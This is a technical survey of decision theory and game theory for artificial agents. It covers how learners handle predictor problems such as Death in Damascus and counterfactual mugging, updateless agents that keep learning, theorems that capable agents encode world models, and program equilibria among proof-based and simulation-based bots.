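Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts the agent's policy and chooses a city with the same probabilities, and the agent earns 10 if it goes to the other city. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose between Damascus and Aleppo with a fair coin, which earns 5 on average. A common type of learner takes the action it currently rates highest, except when it occasionally explores at random. It never mixes evenly, so it can't converge. If it goes to the lower-rated city 10% of the time, it earns only 1.8 on average (10 × 2 × 0.1 ×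 0.9).

Learners that choose by softmax do better here. They take every action with some probability but favour those with higher estimates, and a setting called the temperature controls how strongly they favour them. In a variant where an agent caught in Aleppo still gets 5, the best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. Softmax learners reliably found this policy in simulations if the temperature fell slowly enough.

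But slow cooling isn't always enough. Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem whose only strongly ratifiable policy mixes the actions equally, and whose rewards push a softmax learner away from that policy whenever it gets close. They prove that such a learner almost surely never converges. They conjecture that the same holds in a version of rock-paper-scissors where the opponent copies the learner's probabilities, with a reward of 1 for a win and −10 for a loss. In their simulations of that game, explore-and-exploit learners cycled between the three moves, and each cycle took longer than the last.

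The predictor's source code would help these learners, but they could manage without it in the Newcomb case. An agent that spent a long stretch at p = 0.9 and another at p = 0.1 would average 9.5 and 5.5, and could infer that it would earn more by one-boxing more often. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work on learners that assign values to whole policies, and these learners generally converge to the best policy they consider. The agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) also compares policies and one-boxes when the predictor is accurate enough, but it receives the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so it has nothing to learn.

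### A payoff in a branch that never happens

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* describes a harder problem. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, has tossed a fair coin that landed tails, and it asks the agent for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Once the coin has landed tails, the agent loses $100 by paying and gets nothing in return. Causal and evidential decision theorists refuse to pay, as LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* reports, while UDT recommends paying.

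The updateless calculation doesn't require the agent to be certain that Omega rewards payers on heads. If the agent's prior gives this probability t, the policy of paying is worth $5,000t − $50, which is positive whenever t is above 1%. But the agent needs some basis for t. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* raises the same issue about the 0.5 in the calculation, which comes from Omega's statement that the coin was fair. Omega's statement is also the agent's only evidence of what would have happened on heads.

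Kosoy thinks it is unclear how any agent could learn from observation that Omega's reward on heads depends on whether the agent would pay on tails. No round includes both the payment and the reward. On tails, the agent pays or refuses, and nothing else happens. On heads, it receives $10,000 or nothing, and Omega doesn't ask it for anything.

Repeating the game with fresh coins helps only indirectly. An agent that pays on tails may notice that it gets money on heads, but the same would happen if Omega simply rewarded agents with a record of paying. According to the wiki, Yudkowsky thinks an agent should pay in the repeated game for the sake of later rounds. That is a good reason to pay, but it is an ordinary causal reason and doesn't apply in the last round.

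An agent with the world program could read what happens on heads even after the coin has landed tails, because the code contains both branches. Knowing the source code therefore helps more here than in repeated Newcomb, where a learner could discover how its choices relate to its payoffs by observing the outcomes.

Kosoy's solution is to let the agent make a binding commitment to pay before the toss. On heads, agents that have committed receive $10,000 and the others receive nothing. Committing earns an average of $4,950 per round and not committing earns nothing, so an ordinary learner can discover over many rounds that committing earns more.

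Demski objected that an agent might make foolish, permanent commitments before it had learned enough about the world. Kosoy answered that commitments must expire after a finite time, which the agent could perhaps choose. Demski accepted that this would usually work, but not in games where several agents hurry to commit first. Kosoy also doubted that every sophisticated agent ought to solve counterfactual mugging. Kosoy said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that infra-Bayesianism, a later theory based on sets of probability distributions, solves this problem and many like it in a fully formal way.

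### Being updateless and still learning

An updateless agent pays Omega because it judges its policy by the prior it had before the coin toss. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) asks how the agent got the right prior. Theorists usually give the agent the probabilities in the problem statement from the start, but a realistic agent would begin with a broad prior and gradually learn what kind of problem it was facing.

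A broad prior gives weight to strange possibilities, and an agent that never updates keeps giving them the same weight whatever it observes. In Demski's example, the agent's prior gives 50% to living on Earth and 50% to living in Lizard World, where lizards reward agents whose policy is to refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth. If the reward is worth more than $4,950, refusing has the higher expected value under the agent's prior. The agent will still refuse after years of evidence that it lives on Earth.

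In a comment on Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Yudkowsky argues that an updateless agent does learn, because it reacts to new information as its past self would have wanted. This is true, but in Demski's example the past self wanted to please the lizards. A defender could add that a broad prior also contains worlds that reward the opposite behaviour. These might cancel out the worlds that reward pleasing the lizards, but nothing guarantees this.

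Demski's other example is an endless mugging in which Omega returns every week to ask for another $100, always because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have paid on tails. An updateless agent pays forever, because the bet is as good in the hundredth week as it was in the first. By the hundredth week it has paid $10,000 for the sake of a heads outcome that it knows didn't happen.

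Demski proposes a condition called *Eventual Learning*, under which the agent at time t follows UDT with the beliefs it had at an earlier time f(t), where f(t) increases without limit. For instance, the agent might always use its beliefs from 52 weeks ago, and its original prior during the first year. If Omega keeps returning over one toss, the agent pays $5,200 over 52 weeks, then stops because its year-old beliefs now include the result. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, those beliefs never include the latest result, so the agent can continue to pay. The agent can also stop catering to the lizards once its older beliefs make Lizard World improbable enough.

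The name "open-minded" comes from *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin. Their agents revise their priors when they become aware of possibilities they had never considered, and then re-evaluate their earlier commitments. Demski extends the idea to agents that are still working out which prior they should have.

Demski also suggests letting the heads and tails branches bargain. Suppose that the agent has $500 and Omega will ask for $100 five times, again because of a single toss. The agent maximises the product of its final wealth in the two branches instead of its average wealth. Paying twice leaves $20,500 on heads and $300 on tails, for a product of 6.15 million. Paying three times leaves $30,500 and $200, for a product of 6.1 million, and paying all five times makes the product zero. So the agent pays twice, whereas a UDT agent that values every dollar equally would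 pay all five times. Demski offers this only as a toy analysis.

Demski acknowledges that Eventual Learning has a drawback. The agent can foresee that it will stop paying, and by its current beliefs it would rather bind itself to continue. Demski responds that an agent starting with a broad prior has no reason to trust that prior enough to bind itself. A reader commenting on the essay concludes that no agent can be perfectly updateless and also learn. Demski doesn't claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning, and he leaves open whether some broad prior would let ordinary UDT satisfy it and still handle counterfactual mugging.

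### What competence guarantees about a learned model

Besides asking whether an agent can learn the facts it needs, we can ask what an agent that performs well must have learned. In *General agents need world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that a sufficiently capable agent's policy contains an accurate model of its environment, even if nobody designed the agent to have one.

They assume an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent always observes the current state and can reach any state from any other. The probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action and doesn't change over time. The agent receives goals made up of at most n steps, such as reaching one state and then another. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The model consists of estimated probabilities for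 moving from one state to another after a given action. If the true probability is P, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.075 at n = 101 and 0.0075 at n = 10,001. An agent that does only half as well as possible (δ = 0.5) still has a bound of 0.1 at n = 101. For a rare event with P = 0.01, the bound at δ = 0.1 and n = 101 is about 0.015, which is larger than P, so the agent might not have learned that the event can happen at all.

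The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door 70% of the time. The agent's goal is to press it 100 times and have the door open either at most k times or more than k times, and its first action commits it to one of the two. An ideal agent bets on "more than k" for every k up to 69 and on "at most k" from 70 onwards. An observer can infer the 70% from where the agent switches, without looking inside it.

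The agent must be able to pursue goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for immediate outcomes, its policy need not contain any information about the probabilities. The guarantee for longer goals may be more robust than its assumptions suggest. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents violated the assumption about δ by failing completely on some goals, but their policies still yielded models with a low average error. Richens and colleagues prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

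*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) weakens the assumptions by letting the agent randomize its choices and requiring it to do well only on average over a set of bets. It also covers agents that don't observe the full state of their world. Such an agent must still distinguish between two histories that call for opposite, confident bets, or it will lose on at least one of them. This requires memory if the two histories end with the same observation.

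Simple bets don't always reveal exact probabilities in this setting, because an agent that assigns probability 0.6 to the door opening makes the same bet as one that assigns 0.9. Nayebi therefore offers the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Varying that chance reveals the agent's predictions about future observations.

Nayebi's results on causation concern the fully observed case. If choosing an action amounts to intervening on the world, then a competent agent's policy encodes approximately what each intervention would do. It doesn't generally encode counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. For example, suppose that a hidden fair coin controls a lamp. In one world, the lamp lights exactly when the coin lands heads. In another, pressing a button reverses this. The lamp lights half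 the time in both worlds, whether or not anyone presses the button. Suppose that nobody pressed it and the lamp lit. If someone had pressed the button, the lamp would still have lit in the first world but stayed dark in the second. An agent that sees only the button and the lamp can't tell the two worlds apart, however many trials it runs.

In counterfactual mugging, UDT needs to learn only how much each policy would earn on average, because it compares policies from before the coin toss. If the agent can commit in advance, these averages are effects of an intervention, which is why Kosoy's solution works. Without commitment, the amount Omega pays on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails. The theorems don't cover that case, because they assume that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The same assumption excludes the version of Newcomb's problem in which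 the predictor responds to the agent's probabilities.

The assumption that choosing amounts to intervening causes trouble in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and fills the box half the time. A learner finds the box full in 99% of the rounds in which it takes one box. A causal decision theorist would put the chance at 50% under an intervention, because the choice can't change what is already in the box. Nayebi's error bound includes an allowance for the difference between these probabilities, which here would have to be 0.49. So the theorem doesn't settle whether a competent agent has learned the causal theorist's 50%.

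Functional and proof-based decision theorists also need an account of how to reason about *counterpossibles*, which are logically impossible suppositions. Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent embedded in its world has to reason about them. If a deterministic program returns 1, for example, supposing that it returns 2 contradicts mathematics. Nayebi's example concerns an unknown coin in a world where either action is possible, so it doesn't show whether an agent could learn to reason well about the outputs of its own program.

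## Cooperation between programs that read each other's code

A learner needs repeated encounters to find out how a predictor responds to it. Two programs that meet only once have no history to learn from, but they may not need one if each can read the other's source code. In a *program game*, each player submits a program to play an ordinary game, here the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs an action, and the players collect the payoffs. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player could earn more by submitting a different one.

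Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004, but the idea is older. In the 1980s, the economist Ken Binmore imagined players exchanging their code before a game, though he still regarded cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates with itself (Oesterheld 2022, *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*).

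### Exact copies

Researchers now call that program CliqueBot. It uses quining to obtain its own text and cooperates only if its opponent's text is identical. With the payoffs used earlier, two CliqueBots earn 2 each. If one player switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, so CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Two CliqueBots are therefore a program equilibrium. So are two programs that always defect, because neither player can make the other program cooperate by switching.

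CliqueBot needs its opponent's exact text, which it compares with its own without analyzing what the text does. It defects against a program that behaves exactly as it does if the two texts differ by a single space. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between cliques. CliqueBot could carry a list of other acceptable programs, but someone would have to choose them in advance.

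### Two FairBots

Instead of comparing texts, a program could run its opponent to see what it does. But if the opponent does the same, neither finishes unless the programs sometimes act without running each other. FairBot instead cooperates if Peano Arithmetic proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, as Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. This isn't obvious, since each one's action depends on a proof about the other. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty to predict the outcome in a version of this case. Around 95% predicted that the proof search would fail and the programs would defect.

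Barasz and colleagues give a proof that doesn't assume the two programs have the same text. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first".

1. The second FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of A. So arithmetic can prove, from the code, that if A is provable then B is true. In the same way, it can prove that if B is provable then A is true.
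2. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable. Combined with step 1, this means that arithmetic proves "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B are true".
3. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic therefore proves "A and B".
4. Each FairBot's search finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

In the five-and-ten problem, the same theorem made an agent take the five. Whether the theorem helps or harms depends on what a program does when it finds a proof. CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though this rule seems friendlier than FairBot's. The proof is the one above with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged.

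FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate. Barasz and colleagues define a class of *modal agents*, whose actions depend only on what is provable about the opponent's behaviour towards them and towards certain simpler programs. They prove that a modal agent treats two opponents alike if it is provable in arithmetic that the opponents always act alike. Modal agents therefore use an opponent's source code only to determine what is provable about the opponent's behaviour.

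### Why PrudentBot needs a stronger system

FairBot cooperates even with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues count this as a fault. They argue that nobody with a cold would feel obliged to infect their friends to repay the virus for not mutating and putting them in hospital.

Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if its opponent passes two tests:

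- Peano Arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PA+1 is Peano Arithmetic with the extra axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent.

CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and other PrudentBots pass both tests, and PrudentBot cooperates with them.

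The second test needs the extra axiom because it requires a proof that a search fails. FairBot defects against DefectBot because arithmetic doesn't prove that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so showing that arithmetic fails to prove even one sentence also shows that it is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. If PrudentBot used ordinary arithmetic for both tests, it could no longer cooperate with its own copies.

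PrudentBot can't simply omit the second test either. Barasz and colleagues prove that any modal agent that considers only how its opponent treats it, and that provably cooperates with FairBot, also cooperates with CooperateBot.

With unlimited time to search for proofs, the four programs earn the following:

| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against an exact copy | Against a rewritten copy |
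|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| CupodBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

PrudentBot does best here, but no program does best against every opponent. For any program, someone can write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with all others. This is similar to the "evil" decision problems that can be constructed to make any given decision theory do badly.

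### Proofs of limited length

FairBot's search might never end, so it isn't yet a program that a computer could run. Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources, which also covers a FairBot that considers only proofs of at most k characters. This bounded FairBot is now known as DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". CupodBot, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", has a bounded version too:

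```
def DupocBot(opponent):
    if proof_search(k, "opponent(DupocBot) == C"): return C
    else: return D

def CupodBot(opponent):
    if proof_search(k, "opponent(CupodBot) == D"): return D
    else: return C
```

The bounded theorem concerns a statement about programs with limit k, such as "DupocBot cooperates with its copy". Suppose the proof system can prove that, for every k above some number, the statement is true if it has a proof of at most k characters. Then the system can prove the statement itself for every k above some possibly larger number. DupocBot meets this condition because it cooperates whenever it finds such a proof.

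The proof must also be short enough for DupocBot to find. One general proof of fixed length covers all large values of k. Applying it to a particular k adds roughly the number of symbols needed to write k, which is only 30 binary digits for a billion. The limit on proof length therefore grows much faster than the proof as k increases, so the proof fits once k is large enough.

If k is too small, the two programs fail in different ways. With a limit of ten characters, DupocBot can't prove anything useful, so it defects, even against its own copy, and therefore never gets 0. CupodBot with the same limit can't prove that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates and gets 0. Critch and colleagues say that a billion characters, around 200,000 pages, should be more than enough for that proof.

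Nobody has calculated how large k must be for two DupocBots to cooperate. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists this as an open problem and asks whether the threshold grows only polynomially with the length of the programs. The search could also be very slow, because checking every string in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof. If both programs checked the right proof first, they would cooperate almost immediately. Unlike in the five-and-ten problem, search order doesn't change the result, because DupocBot only checks whether one particular sentence has a proof.

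Shorter proofs also save time. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* replaces Löb's theorem with a lemma by James Payor, which makes the proofs about three times more efficient. Let E be the sentence "everyone in the group cooperates". Each agent cooperates if it can prove the conditional "if E is provable, then E is true". Suppose E is provable. Then the conditional is provable too, because it ends in E, so every agent cooperates and E is true. This reasoning proves the conditional, so the agents can find the proof and all cooperate. Unlike the usual proof of Löb's theorem, it doesn't need a sentence that refers to itself.

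### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The symmetry between the two programs isn't enough to prove this. If it guaranteed that they took opposite actions, the conjecture would follow, because DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. But as Critch and colleagues noted, exchanging C and D in the programs doesn't exchange them in the proof checker that both use. As far as anyone knew, a sentence about cooperation might have a short proof while the matching sentence about defection had only a long one.

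In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) repair the argument by using a proof system that consists of Peano Arithmetic with two extra symbols, one for each action. An added axiom specifies that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, but not which is which. Swapping the symbols throughout a valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. Duclaux and colleagues call this swap *transposition*. They also had to find a way to name programs inside a sentence so that transposition turns each program's name into the name of its mirror image.

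Transposition turns DupocBot into CupodBot and vice versa. If one program's search succeeds, so does the other's, so the two programs always take opposite actions when they play each other. DupocBot can't be the one that cooperates, so it defects and earns 3, while CupodBot cooperates and earns 0. This holds for every k, but it depends on the proof system as well as the two programs. The argument doesn't cover proof systems in which the two actions play different roles.

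Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean 4, a programming language for computer-verified proofs. The formalization has about 159,000 lines and took about two months, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it. It adds no axioms to Lean's standard three. It also proves that the proof system can verify its own proofs without too much extra length, which earlier work had assumed. Critch and colleagues assumed that the length of the verification grows in proportion to the length of the original proof. Duclaux and colleagues prove a much weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, but this is enough for the bounded version of Löb's theorem.

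They also correct Critch and colleagues' claim that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". If it finds a proof of this sentence, it defects, which makes the sentence true because its first half is false. By Löb's theorem, DIMCID finds such a proof against every opponent once k is large enough, so it always defects. The proof is spurious in the same way as the one in the five-and-ten problem.

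### Proving that a search fails

Löb's theorem helps when finding a proof makes the proved sentence true. Some matches instead depend on whether a program can prove that another program's search fails. For example, CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent's source code is identical to CupodBot's. It defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. The search fails against DupocBot, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. But DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove this, and its proof must show, in at most k characters, that a search through all proofs of at most k characters fails.

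A true statement about what a program does may have no proof within a given length. Suppose a program cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that it defects against its own copy, and otherwise defects. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, and the proof's conclusion would be false. A sound proof system rules this out, so the search fails and the program defects. It is then true that the program defects against its copy, but no proof of at most k characters shows this.

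Whether DupocBot can find its proof about CupodTrollBot is linked to an open question in logic. Nobody knows whether the system can prove in about n symbols that it has no contradiction of length n or less, though the proof must have at least some fixed power of n symbols. If DupocBot can find its proof, then about n symbols are enough, and both programs cooperate. If it can't, DupocBot defects and earns 3.

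The same question arises for a bounded PrudentBot, which must prove that its opponent's search fails against DefectBot. The version that Duclaux and colleagues study uses the limit k for both tests. It defects against CooperateBot, as it should. When it plays DupocBot or a copy of itself, both programs cooperate if the necessary proofs fit within k and defect otherwise. The unbounded PrudentBot avoids this difficulty by using PA+1. A much higher limit for the second test might have a similar effect, because a long enough proof can check each shorter candidate.

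### Which steps need the code?

The proof that two FairBots cooperate uses their code only in step 1, and only to establish that each will cooperate if it can prove that the other will. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions could establish something similar by inspecting each other's policies, culture and staff. If each is disposed to cooperate once it knows that the other will, a joint statement saying so could be enough to make both cooperate. But FairBot accepts only formal proofs, which have to start from the opponent's exact code or an equally precise description of it.

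Critch's results cover many opponents besides copies. Roughly, if a program always cooperates with programs whose cooperation is easy to verify, then DupocBot cooperates with it when k is large. Oesterheld shows that DupocBot, PrudentBot and several other programs all cooperate with one another. In all these matches, though, each program has its opponent's full text.

Steps 2 and 3 depend on the proof system. The two FairBots don't need identical systems, as long as their systems share a part strong enough for the whole argument. Barasz and colleagues point out that a FairBot using PA+1 will cooperate with one whose axioms include "Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent", even though the two sets of axioms contradict each other. PrudentBot is less flexible, because its second test needs a stronger system than its first. *Comparing Payor & Löb* warns more generally that small differences in the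 strength of the participants' proof systems can determine whether this kind of cooperation succeeds.

In step 4, each FairBot has to find the proof, so a bounded version needs a high enough limit. None of the four steps requires the proof system to be sound (to prove only true sentences), so a FairBot with a false axiom can still cooperate.

But the separate guarantee that no opponent can exploit FairBot requires soundness. If FairBot cooperates, it has found a proof that its opponent cooperates. If the proof system is sound and the opponent really runs the code it has shown, then the opponent does cooperate. This argument doesn't use Löb's theorem and holds for every value of k.

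FairBot can be exploited if its axioms are unsound or if the code it reads is not the code its opponent runs. Suppose its axioms include the false statement that Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent, and it meets a program that cooperates if Peano Arithmetic proves 0 = 1 and otherwise defects. FairBot can prove that this program cooperates, so it cooperates, but the program defects and FairBot gets 0. FairBot also gets 0 if an opponent shows it a copy of FairBot's own code and then runs DefectBot, because its proof, though valid, is about the code it was shown. Barasz and colleagues describe perfectly reliable exchange of source code as one of the most artificial features of their setup.

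The opponent can behave randomly, as long as its code makes the probabilities known. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DupocBot that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. For q = 0.9 and a large enough k, two copies both cooperate at least 80% of the time, or at least 81% if their random choices are independent. But one will sometimes cooperate while the other defects. An agent that doesn't know which program its opponent is running has a different problem, because it has no single piece of source code to start a proof from.

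### Programs that ignore the payoffs

The code of DupocBot, CupodBot, CliqueBot, FairBot and PrudentBot contains no payoffs, so these programs would act in the same way if cooperation were worth nothing. Unlike the proof-based agents that choose a box in Newcomb's problem, they don't need the text of a world program to find out how good each outcome is. They need only their own code, their opponent's code and, for all but CliqueBot, a proof system.

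The person who chooses the program does need to know the payoffs. Two FairBots are an equilibrium because a player who switched to another program could earn more than 2 only by defecting while FairBot cooperates, which never happens. This reasoning depends on the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If mutual defection instead gave each player −10 and a lone cooperator still got 0, FairBot would defect against DefectBot and get −10, when cooperating would have given it 0.

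With more than two actions, even the program may need some information about the payoffs. Critch and colleagues add a third action, "encroach", which is more tempting than defection and does more harm to the other player. They suggest a program that first looks for a proof of mutual cooperation, then for a proof of mutual defection, and encroaches if it finds neither. The program doesn't need exact payoffs, but its designer must rank the outcomes by preference. Critch and colleagues leave open how to build a bounded version, because its second search should count only if the first has failed.

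## Cooperation when the code is only partly visible

FairBot needs its opponent's complete source code because its proofs start from that code. Other programs can cooperate with less information. Some only run their opponent, some receive only a measure of how similar it is to them, and some have only partial information about which program it is.

### Running the opponent instead of reading it

Two programs that run each other need some way to stop. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, provides one by having the program cooperate outright with a small probability ε and otherwise copy what its opponent does:

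```
def GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    if random() < eps: return C
    return opponent(GroundedFairBot)
```

Suppose that ε is 0.05 and two copies meet. The first cooperates immediately with probability 0.05 and otherwise simulates the second, which does the same. The chance that this chain of simulations continues past n levels is about 0.95ⁿ, or 0.6% for n = 100. The chain therefore stops with probability one, after an average of (1 − ε)/ε = 19 simulations. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one that ran it copies its move, and so on back to the start, so both players cooperate.

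An opponent does better by cooperating with GroundedFairBot than by defecting. The simulated opponent receives the same input as the real one, so both cooperate with the same probability p. GroundedFairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. With the payoffs used so far for the Prisoner's Dilemma (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 3 and 0 otherwise), the opponent earns 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p on average, which increases with p if ε is below one half. At ε = 0.05, an opponent earns 1.1 by always defecting and 2 by always cooperating.

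Oesterheld compares GroundedFairBot to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The program's outright cooperation corresponds to the first round. The same method turns other repeated-game strategies that depend only on the opponent's last move into programs for a single game. The programs also share the strategies' weaknesses. Tit for tat loses a little to a constant defector in the first round, and GroundedFairBot earns 0.95 against DefectBot's 1.1.

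GroundedFairBot needs no proof system, so its opponent could be a neural network about which nobody can prove anything. But it needs an exact copy of the opponent that it can run, and the opponent must not be able to tell a simulation from the real game. It can also be slow. Filan points out in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) that two copies with a very small ε simulate each other many times without producing any new information, whereas one proof by Löb's theorem is enough.

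### More players

With three players, a program might try to simulate both opponents. At ε = 0.05, each program then starts 1.9 new simulations on average, and each of those starts 1.9 more. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that the probability that the simulations ever finish is at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 5%.

Sometimes a program can simulate one opponent at random instead. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma where each cooperator gives everyone 1 and each defector keeps 2, copying a randomly chosen opponent is an equilibrium if ε is at most 1/3. But this fails in games where a player has to punish one particular defector, because a program that sees one opponent defect can't tell whether that opponent started it or was punishing the third player.

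Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts immediately. Otherwise, it simulates all the programs, including itself, on shortened versions of the sequence. The simulated programs have lower counts, so the simulations can't go on forever. The program then chooses its action based on the whole simulated history. It must store the results of earlier simulations, because repeating them would make the average running time infinite for small ε.

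These programs can sustain any average payoffs that the players could achieve by coordinating their actions, provided that each player gets more than the others could limit them to. Game theorists call a result of this kind a folk theorem.

Without shared random numbers, simulation can sustain less cooperation. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, but a single lawyer can't stop a defector.

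Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4. She bases this decision on a random number that stays the same throughout an opponent's chain of simulations, so each opponent sees her defect either in every simulated round or in none. Each opponent therefore detects the defection with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other. If they hire lawyers whenever they detect it, both do so at most 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 still averages at least 10.75. If they respond by defecting instead, she averages at least 10.66. Either way she earns more than 10, so full cooperation isn't an equilibrium.

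Cooper and colleagues prove that programs can't sustain full cooperation among the pirates without shared randomness if they use one another's code only by running it and can't refuse to halt as a punishment. Programs that can read one another's code can sustain it by comparing texts. Each pirate could submit a version of CliqueBot that hires a lawyer if either of the other texts differs from its own. Anyone who submitted a different program would then get 9.

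The Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above doesn't have this problem, because each player's action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff whatever the others do. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for all games with this property, without shared randomness.

Simulating the opponent more than once can also help. Suppose that player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, who receives double and can either keep all $6 or return $4. If player 1's program simulates player 2 once and sends the money only if the simulation returns $4, player 2 can keep everything a quarter of the time and average $2.25, compared with $2 from always returning $4. If the program simulates player 2 twice, with independent random numbers, and sends the money only if both simulations return $4, player 2 can't average more than $2, however often it keeps everything.

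### Private information

A player may know something that isn't in its program's code, such as the lowest price it would accept. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) study games in which players can choose to disclose such information credibly. Cooper and colleagues describe the programs in that paper as a variant of GroundedFairBot that makes mutual commitments to disclose. Each program has a small probability of following an agreed strategy without simulating anyone. Otherwise it simulates all its opponents, follows the agreement if they do, and punishes a player who doesn't. A shared random device makes all the programs stop simulating at the same depth.

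DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a version of the folk theorem for these games, so the players' private information needn't prevent cooperation. However, they assume more than Cooper and colleagues do, because their programs observe one another's randomisation probabilities directly. The players must also reveal their source code. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that this may be impractical and that different players' commitments may be incompatible.

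### A single number

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study agents that can neither read nor run each other's code. Each agent sees only a number, usually noisy, that measures how different the two agents' policies are. A mediator might provide this number, or the agents might notice that the same code base produced them both.

In the main example, both players get 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Each player chooses a threshold for their agent. Each agent then sees a number, which is the difference between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. The agent cooperates if this number is no higher than its threshold.

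If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. Suppose one player lowers theirs to 0.9 to defect more often. The thresholds now differ by 0.1, so this player's agent cooperates only if its noise is at most 0.8, which happens 80% of the time. The other agent cooperates only if its noise is at most 0.9, which happens 90% of the time. The player who lowered the threshold now averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.9, less than the 3 they got when both agents always cooperated. More generally, a player who lowers their threshold by d, up to one half, averages 3 − d.

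If mutual cooperation gives each agent G and a lone defector gets G + 1, the same change yields G − (G − 2)d, so cooperation is stable as long as G is at least 2. But full cooperation is one of many equilibria. The agents are also in equilibrium if both thresholds are 0.4, so that each cooperates 40% of the time, or if both are zero, so that both always defect.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues also prove a folk theorem. For any outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the other could hold them to, some difference score makes that outcome an equilibrium. It is enough for the score to be 0 if both players submit the prescribed policies and 1 otherwise. Each prescribed policy punishes the other player when it sees a 1.

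This is less impressive than it sounds, because the score needn't measure similarity in the ordinary sense. To support an outcome in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only two-thirds of the time, it might have to rate their policies as more alike than two identical copies. The agents need only one bit of information, but whoever designs the score must be able to recognise the prescribed policies.

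A second theorem rules out such lopsided outcomes for more natural scores. It covers symmetric games in which each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff. The score must treat the players alike, be lowest for copies, and carry little information when it is high. An equilibrium then gives both players the same payoff if no other equilibrium is better for one player and at least as good for the other.

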